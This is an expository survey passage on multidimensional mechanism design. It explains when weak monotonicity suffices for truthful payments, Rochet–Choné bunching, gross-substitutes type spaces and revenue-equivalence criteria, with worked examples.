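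Because U is continuous, the outcomes on the two sides of a boundary can differ only in the direction perpendicular to it. As the type moves along the boundary, U must change at the same rate whether we calculate it with the outcome on one side or the other. In the two-good menu above, the types who buy nothing and those who buy both goods meet along the line t₁ + t₂ = 0.862. The outcome jumps there by (1,1), which is perpendicular to the line.

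Now suppose the seller wants to give the first good to every type with t₁ + t₂ ≥ 1 and nothing to the others. The jump in the allocation is (1,0), which is not perpendicular to the boundary. Boundary types would have to be indifferent about buying the first good, so its price would have to equal t₁ for all of them. This is impossible because the good can have only one price, while t₁ takes every value from 0 to 1 along the boundary.

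### Auctions in which losers care who wins

Jehiel and colleagues developed this test for auctions in which a buyer cares who gets the object if she does not. For example, a firm may lose profits if a competitor wins a patent. Each buyer's type lists her payoff for each of the N buyers who could win, and her payoff is zero if the seller keeps the object. They assume that types are independent across buyers, that each type is drawn from a box with a positive density in its interior, and that utility is linear in money.

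A buyer's report affects her own and her rivals' probabilities of winning. Averaged over the other buyers' types, these probabilities form a vector q(t), and her expected value is t·q(t). The convex-utility theorem therefore applies to each buyer separately. A mechanism is incentive compatible exactly when, for each buyer, q is weakly monotone and path independent and the expected payment equals t·q(t) minus the line integral of q from a fixed type to t, minus a constant.

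With two buyers and an object that the seller always sells, we can see how an ordinary auction passes this test. If the patent is worth 8 to a firm and it would lose 3 if its rival won, winning is better than losing by 11. In a second-price auction the firm should therefore bid 11. Let t₁ be its payoff from winning and t₂ its payoff when the rival wins, so its bid is t₁ − t₂. If a bid of b wins with probability Q(b), then

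q(t) = (Q(t₁ − t₂), 1 − Q(t₁ − t₂)).

The type has two dimensions, but the allocation depends on only one number. When Q has a derivative Q′, the derivative matrix has Q′ on the diagonal and −Q′ off it. This matrix is symmetric, and it is positive semidefinite because a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning.

With more buyers, each bids her value for the object minus the average of her payoffs when the others win. Jehiel and colleagues prove that a second-price auction with an entry fee then raises the most revenue among a class of auctions with one-dimensional bids in which the seller always sells. The result requires symmetric buyers, externalities that all have the same sign, and virtual values that rise with the bid. A reserve price makes path independence harder to satisfy. The perpendicularity condition then becomes a differential equation for the boundary of the set of types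 that bid below the reserve.

The participation constraint also changes, because a buyer who stays out still suffers if a rival wins. When all externalities are negative, the seller's harshest threat is to give the object to a rival of any buyer who refuses to take part. The seller still needs to check the constraint for only one type of each buyer, the one with the lowest value for the object and the smallest losses when others win.

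### Why revenue is hard to maximise

For a single buyer with density g, the theorem turns the search for the best mechanism into a search for a function. The seller chooses a convex U to maximise

∫ [t·∇U(t) − U(t)] g(t) dt,

where ∇U is the gradient of U. U must be nonnegative so that every type takes part, and its slopes must lie between 0 and 1 because they are probabilities. Kinks do not affect the integral, because a convex function has a gradient at almost every type.

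With one good, Myerson went further and eliminated U, which left a separate choice of winning probability at each type. *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening* (Rochet and Choné, 1998) gives two reasons why this step fails with several goods. First, the seller cannot choose outcomes type by type, because an arbitrary f is not path independent. Second, a type's utility can be written as an integral of f along infinitely many routes, and each route attributes the cost of that utility to the outcomes of different types. There is only one direct route from the lowest type when there is one good, but with several goods the relevant routes follow the binding incentive constraints, which depend on the allocation the seller is trying to find.

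The solutions can be strange even with two goods. Rochet reports Gregory Pavlov's result for values that are independent and uniform between c and c + 1. When c is above 0 but below about 0.077 (misprinted as 0.77 in Rochet's survey), the best menu includes lotteries that offer one good for certain and the other with some probability. For some other distributions, the best menu may need infinitely many items. Sergiu Hart and Philip Reny showed that the seller's maximum revenue can fall when the buyer's values rise, which cannot happen with one good.

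### The tree of binding constraints

With finitely many types, Rochet first finds the lowest utilities that make a given allocation truthful, and then looks for the seller's best allocation. For the first step, we add a fictitious type that represents not buying and has zero utility. Each type's lowest possible utility is the largest sum of incremental utilities along any path from the fictitious type to that type. If each type has only one best path, these paths form a tree that starts at the fictitious type, and its branches are the binding constraints. Under single crossing the tree is a single line, but with several goods the tree can change with the allocation.

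Consider the types a = (2,1), b = (1,2) and c = (2,2). The seller gives a the outcome (1, 1/2), gives b the outcome (1/4, 1), and gives c both goods for certain. Suppose a and b get their lowest utility, zero. Type c values the second good by 1 more than a does, so she can get 1/2 by reporting a. She values the first good by 1 more than b does, so she can get 1/4 by reporting b. The lowest utility the seller can give c is therefore 1/2, and the constraint that stops her from reporting a binds.

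The seller can now raise b's chance of getting the first good from 1/4 to 1/2 and charge b another 1/4, without leaving c any more utility. Beyond 1/2, further increases add to c's utility, because the binding constraint is then the one that stops her from reporting b. The utility the seller must leave c therefore has a kink at 1/2, where the two constraints tie, and this gives the seller a reason to move there. Rochet notes that such ties can occur at the optimal allocation. A formula like Myerson's virtual value works only if we can tell in advance which constraints will bind.

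### Products with two qualities

Rochet and Choné study a seller who designs a range of products, each with two qualities, q₁ and q₂. Each buyer buys at most one unit, and a buyer of type t values it at t·q. In a standard case, a product costs (q₁² + q₂²)/2 to make, and types are uniform on the square [1,2]². A seller who knew the buyer's type would supply q = t.

Applying Myerson's method to each quality separately does not maximize the seller's profit. It gives qᵢ = 2tᵢ − 2 and U(t) = (t₁ − 1)² + (t₂ − 1)², so every type except (1,1) gets positive utility. If the seller then raises all prices by 0.01, the increase brings in almost 0.01 more per buyer, and only the types with utility below 0.01 leave. They make up 0.8% of buyers and were buying products of very low quality, so the seller loses only about 0.0013 in profit from their leaving. With one quality, the same increase would drive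 away 10% of buyers and cost slightly more than it brought in. Mark Armstrong had shown in 1996 that a seller with several products typically gains by excluding some buyers.

Exclusion then conflicts with convexity. If the seller could ignore the convexity requirement, the best U would be zero for some types near the lower edges of the square but positive for types halfway between them. This is impossible because the halfway type's value for any product is the average of the two outer types' values, so she can't gain from buying it if neither of them does. The seller responds by giving many types the same product, which economists call *bunching*. With one good, reasonable assumptions on the distribution rule out bunching. Rochet and Choné show that with several dimensions it occurs in most cases, even when the distribution is very regular.

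In their solution, the 7.5% of buyers with t₁ + t₂ below about 2.387 buy nothing. Just above that line, all types with the same total get the same product, with equal levels of both qualities. At a total of 2.4, for example, each level is 0.05, whereas a fully informed seller would supply type (1, 1.4) with qualities 1 and 1.4. Types with high values each get their own product. Rochet and Choné concluded that the product range was a straight line from (0,0) to (1,1) joined to the square [1,2]².

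That last conclusion was wrong. In 2010 Ivar Ekeland and Santiago Moreno-Bromberg solved a discretised version of the problem and found that a smooth curve joins the line to the square. Rochet compares the corrected shape to a stingray and adds that the main economic finding still holds, since high types have more variety to choose from than low types. Robert McCann and Kelvin Zhang later gave a description, summarised by Kolesnikov, that rests partly on proofs and partly on simulations. It keeps the triangle of excluded types and the parallel bunches next to it. Beyond these are two regions where the bunches are still line segments but their angle varies. The border between these regions and the types with individual products must be found as part of the solution, and a closed-form solution looks impossible.

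Guillaume Carlier, Xavier Dupuis, Rochet and John Thanassoulis computed the tree of binding constraints for a 5 × 5 grid of types on [1,2]². Near the top right corner, the only binding constraints stop a type from reporting the neighbour below or to the left. Further down, constraints begin to bind between types that cannot be ranked, such as (1, 1.5) and (1.25, 1), because each has the higher value for one quality. Near the bottom left corner, constraints bind between types that are not neighbours, and types bunch along the lines t₁ + t₂ = 2.5 and t₁ + t₂ = 3.

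The problem is harder still with several bidders, because the bidders' probabilities of winning any given good must sum to at most one. In *Beckmann's approach to multi-item multi-bidder auctions*, Kolesnikov, Sandomirskiy and colleagues (2022) add this restriction to the search over convex utility functions and compute approximate solutions for two goods with uniform values. Even in this basic case, they find no sign that an elementary formula describes the best auction.

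## When comparing types in pairs is enough

The rule on the unit square, which uses infinitely many outcomes, passes every comparison between two types, but no payments make it truthful. If a rule has only finitely many outcomes, the type space is convex, and values are linear in type, then weak monotonicity implies cyclical monotonicity, so the designer only needs to compare types in pairs.

For each outcome a, some price lists would lead every type who should get a to choose it. The rule is implementable if one price list works for all outcomes. With finitely many outcomes, weak monotonicity guarantees only that for any two of them, some price list works for both. *Tropical Geometry and Mechanism Design* (2016) takes the set of price lists that work for each outcome and studies when such sets must have a point in common.

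### Ordered outcomes without lotteries

*Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation* (Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues, 2006) studies rules that choose from a finite set of outcomes without lotteries. A type lists the agent's nonnegative value for each outcome. All types may agree that some outcomes are at least as good as others, and this shared order may rank all of the outcomes, some of them or none. For example, a buyer who can throw goods away values a bundle at least as much as any part of it. The type space is *rich* if it contains every list of nonnegative values that respects the shared order. On a rich type space, a deterministic rule is implementable exactly when it is weakly monotone.

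The proof constructs the prices. Suppose the order ranks no outcomes. We pick any outcome z that the rule uses and make it free. We then give every other outcome k the lowest price at which nobody who gets z would rather buy k. By weak monotonicity, the types who get k value it above z by at least this price, so they do not want to switch to z either.

We still have to rule out a type t who gets k but prefers some third outcome j at these prices. We raise her value for k by a small amount and her value for z by more, so that z is strictly between k and j in her ranking. Richness ensures that this new type is in the type space. She cannot get k, because she prefers z, and she cannot get z, because she prefers j. She must therefore get some other outcome, which she values the same as t does. But she values k more than t does, so t and the new type violate weak monotonicity.

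A rich type space has no upper limit on values. When all types rank the outcomes in the same way, as with numbers of identical units, Bikhchandani and colleagues also allow two kinds of bounded type space. In the first, the value of each extra unit varies independently between zero and a limit. The second is the convex hull of the types that value the first k units at their limits and any further units at zero, with one such type for each k. If the limits fall from one unit to the next, the second space describes buyers with diminishing marginal values.

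Some such assumption is necessary, because a rule on three types can pass every pairwise test and still violate cyclical monotonicity. Requiring the set of types to be connected is not enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues join three such types by line segments and extend the rule to the sides of the resulting triangle. The extended rule is weakly monotone, but no payments make it truthful.

### Two outcomes, then three

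The rich and bounded type spaces are all convex, and convexity alone is enough. Saks and Yu (2005) proved in *Weak monotonicity suffices for truthfulness on convex domains* that if there are finitely many outcomes and the possible lists of values form a convex set, every weakly monotone deterministic rule is implementable. The proof below follows a simpler one that Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues (2010) give in their *Supplement to "Monotonicity and Implementability"*.

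In the allocation graph introduced with Rochet's theorem, the arc from outcome a to outcome b has length L(a,b), the infimum of v(b,t) − v(a,t) over the types t who get b.

With two outcomes, the graph has only one cycle, from a to b and back. Weak monotonicity makes its length nonnegative, so the rule is implementable on any type space, convex or not.

With three outcomes, we can assume that the type space is closed and bounded, because any violation of cyclical monotonicity involves finitely many types and we can replace the type space with their convex hull. The *region* of outcome a is the set of types whose value for a exceeds their value for every other outcome b by at least L(b,a). It contains every type who gets a, and it is convex because values are linear in type.

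Suppose first that some type t* belongs to all three regions. She values a above b by at least L(b,a), and b above a by at least L(a,b). By weak monotonicity these two lengths sum to at least zero, so both inequalities must be equalities:

L(b,a) = v(a,t*) − v(b,t*).

Every arc length is therefore a difference between two of t*'s values, so the lengths around any cycle sum to zero. The designer can price each outcome at its value to t*.

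If no type belongs to all three regions, we cut the type space with a plane. When the regions of a and b do not meet, we cut between them. Each side then lacks a or b, so it has at most two outcomes, and we already know that prices exist there. When every two regions meet, we cut between the region of c and the overlap of the regions of a and b. The side containing the overlap has no c. On the other side the regions of a and b no longer meet, so we cut that side again between them.

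Finally, we join the two sides by shifting one side's indirect utility function by a constant so that it agrees with the other's along the cut. A line segment from a type s on one side to a type t on the other crosses the cut once, and the change in utility from s to t is the integral of f along the segment. As in the previous section, weak monotonicity makes this integral at least f(s)·(t − s), so the subgradient inequality holds and the rule is implementable on the whole type space.

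By induction, the same steps work for any finite number of outcomes. The outcomes can be lotteries, so payments can also make a weakly monotone rule truthful if it uses finitely many lotteries. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a weakly monotone rule, on one of their type spaces, that uses lotteries and cannot be made truthful by any payments, but such a rule must use infinitely many lotteries. On convex type spaces, excluding lotteries matters only because it keeps the number of outcomes finite.

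This limits the theorem's use in Bayesian problems. An auction of several goods may have finitely many possible allocations, but a bidder who averages over her rivals' types usually faces a different list of winning probabilities for each report. The averaged rule then has infinitely many outcomes, even if the auction itself never randomizes.

### A hole in the type space

Suppose a buyer can have at most one of two goods, and her values (t₁,t₂) lie in the unit square. The seller wants to give her

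- nothing if t₁ ≤ 0.6 and t₂ ≤ 0.4,
- good 1 if t₁ ≥ 0.6 and t₁ − t₂ ≥ 0.3,
- good 2 if t₂ ≥ 0.4 and t₁ − t₂ ≤ 0.3,

with ties broken in any way. Buyers at the border between nothing and good 1 must be indifferent, so good 1 has to cost 0.6 more than nothing. For the same reason good 2 has to cost 0.4 more than nothing, and good 1 has to cost 0.3 more than good 2. These requirements contradict each other, because 0.6 − 0.4 is 0.2.

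The rule nevertheless satisfies weak monotonicity wherever it assigns an outcome. It assigns none inside the triangle with corners (0.6, 0.3), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.4). If those types are possible, the seller cannot complete the rule with any of the three outcomes without violating weak monotonicity. For example, a buyer of type (0.63, 0.37) cannot get nothing, because she values good 1 more than some buyers who get it. She cannot get good 2, because some buyers who value it more get nothing. She cannot get good 1, because some buyers who prefer it to good 2 by a larger margin get good 2. If the type space excludes the triangle's interior, comparing types in pairs does not reveal the problem.

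*Monotonicity and Implementability*, by Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues, shows that such a triangle fits into any two-dimensional type space with a hole or a dent. The paper considers finite-valued rules that can use lotteries and can choose no outcome with some probability. Every weakly monotone rule of this kind is implementable if and only if the type space has dimension at most one or its closure is convex. The closure adds the limits of sequences of types, so a type space that consists of the rational points in the unit square still qualifies. Types that lie on a line don't need a convex closure because, as with Myerson's lemma, gaps between them do no harm.

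If the rule must always choose some outcome, so that the probabilities sum to one, adding the same amount to all of a type's values changes none of her comparisons. We should then subtract the average of each type's values from each of them and apply the test to the resulting set. For example, suppose two outcomes are worth x and x², with x between 0 and 1. The types form a non-convex curve in the plane, but only the difference x − x² matters. After the subtraction the types lie on a line, and every weakly monotone rule is implementable.

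In three or more dimensions, a set of types can have a hole without any loop of types being caught around it. For example, a loop on the surface of a ball can slide off. A construction based on line integrals around the hole may therefore fail. Ashlagi and colleagues instead connect distant types who receive the same outcome. These types must pay the same price, which links their utilities even if no path of possible types runs between them.

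The theorem concerns all finite-valued rules on a type space together. Even on a type space that fails the test, comparing types in pairs may be enough for a particular rule, or for every rule that doesn't use lotteries.

### From near each type to everywhere

Archer and Kleinberg, in *Characterizing truthful mechanisms with convex type spaces*, drop the requirement of finitely many outcomes. They still need a convex type space, but a type can be any function that assigns values to outcomes, so the type space may have infinitely many dimensions. They prove that a rule is implementable exactly when it satisfies two local conditions:

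1. *Local weak monotonicity*: each type has a neighbourhood in which she passes the pairwise test against every other type.
2. *Vortex-freeness*: for each type t and each plane through t, there is a neighbourhood of t in which the line integral of f is zero around every triangle in the plane with a corner at t.

Local weak monotonicity implies weak monotonicity everywhere on a convex type space, because the local comparisons add up along the line segment between any two types. Archer and Kleinberg extend the vortex condition from small triangles to large ones by dividing a large triangle into many small ones. The integral around each small triangle is zero, and the integrals along interior sides cancel because each side is crossed once in each direction, so the integral around the large triangle is also zero. Since any closed polygon splits into triangles, f is path independent, and the segment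 argument from the previous section gives cyclical monotonicity. The rule on the unit square fails the vortex condition at every type, since its anticlockwise integral around any triangle is 3/2 times the triangle's area.

It follows that payments can make a rule truthful on the whole type space if they can do so in some neighbourhood of each type, or on every two-dimensional slice of the space. Weak monotonicity is equivalent to implementability on every line, so the general test requires only one more dimension than weak monotonicity does.

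The local result gives another proof of the Saks–Yu theorem. With finitely many outcomes, each type t has a neighbourhood in which types receive only outcomes that types arbitrarily close to t also receive. In that neighbourhood t can serve as the common type t* above, so the rule is implementable there. By the local result, it is then implementable everywhere. With infinitely many outcomes, such a neighbourhood may not exist.

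Archer and Kleinberg also show when a rule built from locally implementable parts is implementable as a whole. Suppose closed pieces with well-behaved borders cover a convex, finite-dimensional type space, with only finitely many pieces near any type. If the rule is locally implementable on each piece and continuous up to the piece's borders, then local weak monotonicity makes the whole rule implementable. Computer programs with if-then branches often produce rules of this form, so a programmer could check each branch separately and then compare outcomes across the borders.

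All of this depends on the type space being convex. In the square with a triangular hole, at most two outcomes appear near any type, so the rule is implementable near every type, even though it is not implementable overall. The three price requirements still conflict if we cut a channel from the hole to the edge of the square, through the types who get good 1, so that the type space no longer surrounds a hole, as long as we keep types near all three borders.

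### Single-peaked preferences and gross substitutes

Many economic assumptions produce type spaces that are not convex. One example is *single-peaked* preferences. The outcomes lie on a line, such as possible sites for a school along a road, and an agent's value falls as the outcome moves away from her favourite in either direction. The average of the single-peaked types (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) is (1.5, 1, 1.5), which has two peaks. Debasis Mishra and coauthors nevertheless showed in 2014 that weak monotonicity implies cyclical monotonicity for single-peaked preferences.

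Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy (2021), in *When is a monotone function cyclically monotone?*, give conditions that cover this case and others. Types are vectors, values are linear in them, and the rule chooses from a finite set. Under three conditions, weak monotonicity is sufficient:

1. The type space is *simply connected*, meaning that it is in one piece and any loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving it.
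2. The region of each outcome the rule uses is path-connected, so that we can travel between any two of its types without leaving it.
3. If the regions of a and b do not meet, the arc from a to b is at least as long as some path between them in which each step joins outcomes whose regions do meet.

The two-good example shows why each is necessary. The triangular hole violates the condition on loops. Cutting the channel removes the hole but splits the region of good 1 in two. If we instead remove all types who get nothing and have t₁ above 0.5, this also opens the hole and every region stays connected, but the region of types who get nothing no longer meets the region of good 1. The direct arc from nothing to good 1 has length 0.6, while the path through good 2 has length 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the third condition fails. The seller cannot find prices in any of these cases.

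The proof uses the *nerve*, a tool from topology. We draw a point for each outcome, join two points if their regions share a type, and fill in a triangle if three regions do. When two regions share a type, the arcs between their outcomes have opposite lengths, equal to differences in that type's values. When three regions share a type, these differences cancel around the cycle through the three outcomes, so its length is zero. Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy prove that the first two conditions make the nerve simply connected. We can then tile any cycle of neighbouring outcomes with filled triangles, so its length is also zero. By the third condition, we can replace each arc between outcomes that are not neighbours with a path through neighbours without making the cycle longer. The new cycle has length zero, so the original cycle cannot have negative length. In the square with the hole, every two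 regions meet but no type belongs to all three, so the nerve is an empty triangle that we cannot tile.

Their main application is to buyers for whom goods are *gross substitutes*. If the prices of some goods rise, such a buyer does not reduce her demand for the goods whose prices stayed the same. This assumption is common in auction and matching theory, partly because it guarantees that market-clearing prices exist for indivisible goods.

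The set of gross-substitutes types is not convex. Suppose one buyer values any bundle that includes good 1 or good 2 at 2, another values any bundle that includes good 2 or good 3 at 2, and each values all other bundles at 0. Both buyers' values satisfy gross substitutes. The average of their values is 1 for good 1 alone, 1 for good 3 alone, and 2 for every other nonempty bundle. At prices of 0.6, 1.3 and 0.6 for goods 1, 2 and 3, a buyer with these average values takes goods 1 and 3. If the price of good 1 rises to 0.8, she switches to good 2 alone. She drops good 3 although its price did not change, which violates gross substitutes.

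Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy prove that every weakly monotone rule that assigns a bundle to each gross-substitutes type is cyclically monotone. Their proof uses additive types, whose value for a bundle is the sum of their values for its goods. Mixing a gross-substitutes type with an additive type gives another gross-substitutes type, so the line segment from an additive type to any other type stays in the type space. The region of each bundle that the rule uses also contains an additive type, one with a large positive value for each good in the bundle and a large negative value for every other good. These facts imply all three conditions. Having just one type with a straight path to all others is not enough. Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy give a counterexample in which the type space is two line segments that share an endpoint.

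The result extends to goods in two classes, where goods in the same class are substitutes and goods in different classes are complements, like left and right shoes. It does not extend to lotteries. Ashlagi and colleagues cite gross substitutes as a type space that fails their test, so on that space some weakly monotone rule with finitely many lotteries has no truthful payments.

### Values that are not linear in type

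Comparing types in pairs may also not be enough on a convex type space when values are not linear in type. Berger, Müller and Naeemi (2014), in *Characterizing implementable allocation rules in multi-dimensional environments*, construct an example with types between 0 and 1 and three outcomes. The table gives the values of three types.

| Type | Gets | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
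| 0 | a | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/2 | b | 0 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| 1 | c | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Between these types, the values are continuous and piecewise linear. The rule gives a to types up to 1/3, b to types between 1/3 and 2/3, and c to the rest. It satisfies weak monotonicity but is not implementable, because giving c to type 0, a to type 1/2 and b to type 1 would raise total value from 4.5 to 5.

The failure has the same cause as before. If we describe each type by its list of values, the interval becomes a bent curve, which is not convex. The theorem of Ashlagi and colleagues therefore applies to the lists of values, but it shows only that some rules fail, not which ones.

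Berger and colleagues replace the pairwise test with a stronger one, which requires the rule to be implementable on every line segment of types. If the type space is a convex set of vectors, each outcome's value is continuous in type and the rule uses finitely many outcomes, then the rule is implementable exactly when it passes this test. When values are linear in type, the test reduces to weak monotonicity. With infinitely many outcomes, implementability on every two-dimensional convex subset of the type space is sufficient, provided that the rule determines payments up to a constant on each line segment. Their proof subdivides triangles, as Archer and Kleinberg's does, but uses shortest-path lengths in the type graph instead of line integrals, so it does not need derivatives.

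*Convex Choice* (Kartik and Kleiner, 2024) identifies when the pairwise test still works. Suppose that for every two outcomes a and b, the difference v(a,t) − v(b,t) never changes direction as t moves along any line segment. If values are also continuous and the type space is convex, every weakly monotone rule with finitely many outcomes is implementable. Linear values satisfy this condition. A loss equal to the squared distance between the outcome and the type also satisfies it, because the squared terms in t cancel when we compare two outcomes. The condition fails in the example of Berger and colleagues, where the advantage of c over a falls from 2 to 1 and then rises back to 2.

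The condition also explains an example by Rakesh Vohra. A buyer values two goods at t₁ and t₂, both between 0 and 1, but needs only one of them, so having both is worth the larger value. She always gets good 1, good 2 or both. For any two of these outcomes, the difference in value depends only on t₁ − t₂, and as t₁ − t₂ increases, it either never falls or never rises. Weak monotonicity is therefore sufficient for deterministic rules.

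Comparing types in pairs is not enough when the rule uses lotteries. Having both goods is worth |t₁ − t₂|/2 more to the buyer than an even chance of either, and this difference first falls and then rises as t₁ − t₂ goes from −1 to 1. Suppose the seller gives her both goods if her values differ by more than 1/2. Otherwise she gets good 2 if t₁ ≤ t₂ and the lottery if t₁ > t₂. This rule is weakly monotone, so it passes the pairwise test, but no payments make it truthful. Good 2 and the lottery must have the same price, or some types with t₁ close to t₂ would misreport. Similarly, both goods must cost 1/4 more than the lottery because of the types whose t₁ exceeds t₂ by about 1/2. But type (0,1), who should get both goods, values good 2 alone just as much, so she will report a type who gets good 2 and save 1/4. Berger and colleagues show that the pairwise test is enough if, for any two lotteries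 the rule uses, the one with the higher chance of good 1 alone has the lower chance of good 2 alone.

Kartik and Kleiner prove that lotteries rule out most non-linear values. Suppose types fill a whole vector space, utilities are differentiable in type, no type is indifferent among all outcomes, and the agent can choose any lottery. Under their version of the condition, either preferences depend on a single weighted sum of the type's components, or they can be represented by utilities that are linear in type, apart from a constant for each outcome. They suggest this is why models with several dimensions so often assume the linear form.

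### Local constraints when payments are already fixed

A related question is whether a mechanism whose payments are already specified must be truthful among all types if it is truthful among nearby types. Carroll (2011), in *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?*, shows that it must be when the set of value lists is convex, even with lotteries.

The telephone example shows how this can fail with non-linear values. Plan A is worth t − t² more than plan B to type t. Suppose the company gives B free to types up to 1/4 and gives A to everyone else for 3/16. Types above 3/4 would prefer B, but their neighbours also have A, so no misreport to a nearby type helps them. Kartik and Kleiner show that, apart from complications with indifferent types, their condition is necessary and sufficient for local truthfulness to guarantee full truthfulness on every line segment. In their setting, the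 condition applies to choices that include any payment. On the full type space, a weaker condition is enough for mechanisms with finitely many choices. It requires that, for any finite menu, the types who strictly prefer a given choice form a connected set. Kartik and Kleiner still favour the test on line segments, because checking every path between two types is impractical.

With single-peaked preferences, however, local truthfulness does not imply full truthfulness, even though weak monotonicity is enough for truthful payments to exist (Mishra, Pramanik and Roy, 2016). For example, suppose no type is indifferent between two outcomes, so the type space splits into separate pieces, one for each ranking. A mechanism that always chooses the same outcome but charges more in one piece than in the others is locally truthful, although buyers in the expensive piece would gain by reporting a type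 from another. Mishra and colleagues prove that local truthfulness does imply full truthfulness if types with the same outcome also pay the same amount.

Kumar and Roy (2024), in *Local incentive compatibility on gross substitutes and other non-convex type-spaces*, prove that without any such addition, local and full truthfulness coincide for gross substitutes and for their extension to two classes of goods. They also give a geometric property that guarantees this on other non-convex type spaces, and show that none of its three conditions can be dropped.

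## When the allocation rule fixes the payments

An allocation rule has the *revenue equivalence* property if any two payment rules that implement it differ only by a constant. With several agents, the constant for one agent may depend on the others' reports. By Myerson's lemma, every implementable rule for a single good has this property when types fill an interval. Hart and Nisan's example lacks it because type 20 can pay either 5 or 6 for the same 50% chance. Heydenreich and colleagues found a criterion that covers both cases and, like Rochet's theorem, allows any type space and any set of outcomes.

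### Distances in both directions

Let dist(s,t) be the infimum of the lengths of all finite paths from type s to type t in the type graph. The arc length ℓ(s,t) limits how much more t can pay than s because of one incentive constraint. The distance also takes account of the limits that pass through other types. If f is implementable, dist(s,t) + dist(t,s) is at least zero, because a path from s to t followed by a path back is a cycle. The criterion is that f has the revenue equivalence property if and only if

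dist(s,t) + dist(t,s) = 0 for all types s and t.

To prove it, take any payment rule p that implements f. Adding the incentive constraints along a path from s to t shows that p(t) − p(s) is at most the length of the path, and therefore at most dist(s,t). The same argument from t to s gives a lower limit, so

−dist(t,s) ≤ p(t) − p(s) ≤ dist(s,t).

If the two distances sum to zero, the limits coincide and every payment difference is fixed.

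For the converse, suppose revenue equivalence holds. Rochet's construction can start from any type, and the resulting payments implement f. If it starts from s, type t pays dist(s,t) more than type s. If it starts from t, type t pays dist(t,s) less than type s. By revenue equivalence, the difference between the two types' payments must be the same in both cases, so dist(s,t) = −dist(t,s) and the distances sum to zero.

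Some truthful payment rule attains each limit, and a weighted average of two truthful payment rules is also truthful, so p(t) − p(s) can take any value between the limits. The sum of the two distances is therefore the length of this range. The arc lengths found earlier give these distances for Hart and Nisan's example.

| Types | Distance up | Distance down | Extra payment of the higher type |
|---|---|---|---|
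| 0 and 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 to 10 |
| 20 and 30 | 15 | −10 | 10 to 15 |
| 0 and 30 | 25 | −10 | 10 to 25 |

If p(0) = 0, the seller can choose type 20's payment, p(20), anywhere in [0,10] and, independently, the difference p(30) − p(20) anywhere in [10,15]. These are the same ranges that Myerson's payment bounds gave earlier.

If types instead fill the interval from 0 to 30 and type s wins with probability s/30, there is no longer any freedom in the payments. The direct trip from 0 to 30 and back has length 30. With stops at 10 and 20 each way, the length is 20 − 10 = 10, and with a stop at every whole number it is 1. Shorter steps bring the total as close to zero as we like.

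### Connected type spaces

The first general uniqueness results concerned efficient rules, which choose the outcome with the highest total value to the agents. *Groves' scheme* makes such a rule truthful in dominant strategies. It pays each agent the total value the others report for the chosen outcome, minus any amount that depends only on the others' reports. Each agent then wants the outcome with the highest total value, and reporting honestly produces it.

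Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1977 that only Groves payments make efficient rules truthful when agents may have any values. Holmstrom's *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (1979) extended the result to *smoothly connected* type spaces, in which a path joins any two types and values change smoothly along it. All convex type spaces are smoothly connected. The envelope formula gives the change in U along the path, and this determines the payments.

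Heydenreich and colleagues prove that, with finitely many outcomes, every implementable rule has the revenue equivalence property if values are continuous in type and the type space is *connected*, meaning that we cannot divide it into two nonempty open parts. The result requires neither efficiency nor smoothness. They derive it from their criterion, but there is also a direct argument. Take two priced menus that implement the same rule f. Each type's indirect utility under a menu is the largest of finitely many continuous functions, so both indirect utilities are continuous, and so is their difference. For type t, that difference equals the difference between the two prices of f(t), so it can take only finitely many values. A continuous function that takes only finitely many values on a connected set is constant, so the difference is the same for every type.

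The argument extends to countably many outcomes if a small change in type has a uniformly small effect on all their values. It does not show that truthful payments exist. The square with a triangular hole is connected, so any deterministic rule implementable on it has only one payment rule, up to a constant, but the hole allows some weakly monotone rules to have no truthful payments.

Payments can be unique even when the type space is not connected. Suppose types fill the interval from 0 to 2 except for the single point 1, and the seller sells the good to everyone above 1. The type space is in two pieces, but the price must still be 1, because there are buyers arbitrarily close to 1 on both sides. A type space is *splittable* if there are two disjoint groups of outcomes, a price for each outcome and a margin ε > 0 such that, at these prices, every type prefers some outcome in one of the groups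 to every outcome in the other by more than ε, and each group attracts at least one type. Chung and Olszewski (2007) show in *A non-differentiable approach to revenue equivalence* that, when there are finitely many outcomes, every implementable rule on a type space has the revenue equivalence property exactly when the type space is not splittable.

If the type space is splittable, we can assign each type its favourite outcome at the given prices. Raising every price in one group of outcomes by less than ε changes no type's choice, so two payment rules that do not differ by a constant make this allocation rule truthful.

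Conversely, suppose two menus implement the same rule, but the second menu's prices exceed the first's by amounts that vary across outcomes. Put the outcomes with the largest price increase in one group and the rest in another, and price each outcome halfway between its two prices. Types who choose from the first group do so even on the second menu, where that group is relatively more expensive, so they strictly prefer it at the halfway prices. The other types strictly prefer the second group at the halfway prices, because they choose from it even on the first menu, where it is relatively more expensive. The type space is therefore splittable.

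If the designer can also choose lotteries over a finite set, there are infinitely many outcomes. For this case, Chung and Olszewski give a sufficient condition that is stronger than connectedness but weaker than the existence of smooth paths.

Conditions on the type space cover all allocation rules at once, while the distance criterion applies to one rule at a time. Suppose types lie between 0 and 10 or between 20 and 30. If the seller sells only to types of at least 25, the price must be 25. If the seller sells to exactly the types in the upper interval, the price can be anything from 10 to 20. The first rule therefore has unique payments even though the type space is splittable.

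### The highest and lowest payments

When payments are not unique, the distances give the highest and lowest ones. Kos and Messner (2008), in *Extremal Incentive Compatible Transfers*, set the payment of an anchor type a to zero. The highest truthful payment of any type t is then dist(a,t), and the lowest is −dist(t,a). Both formulas define truthful payment rules, so one rule maximises every type's payment at once and another minimises it. In Hart and Nisan's example with type 0 as the anchor, the highest payments are 0, 10 and 25, and the lowest are 0, 0 and 10.

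Payments within these bounds do not always make the rule truthful. If types 20 and 30 both pay 10, each payment is within its bounds, but type 20 would report 30 to get the good for certain instead of with probability one half, for the same payment. Truthfulness also restricts the differences between types' payments, which separate bounds on each payment do not capture.

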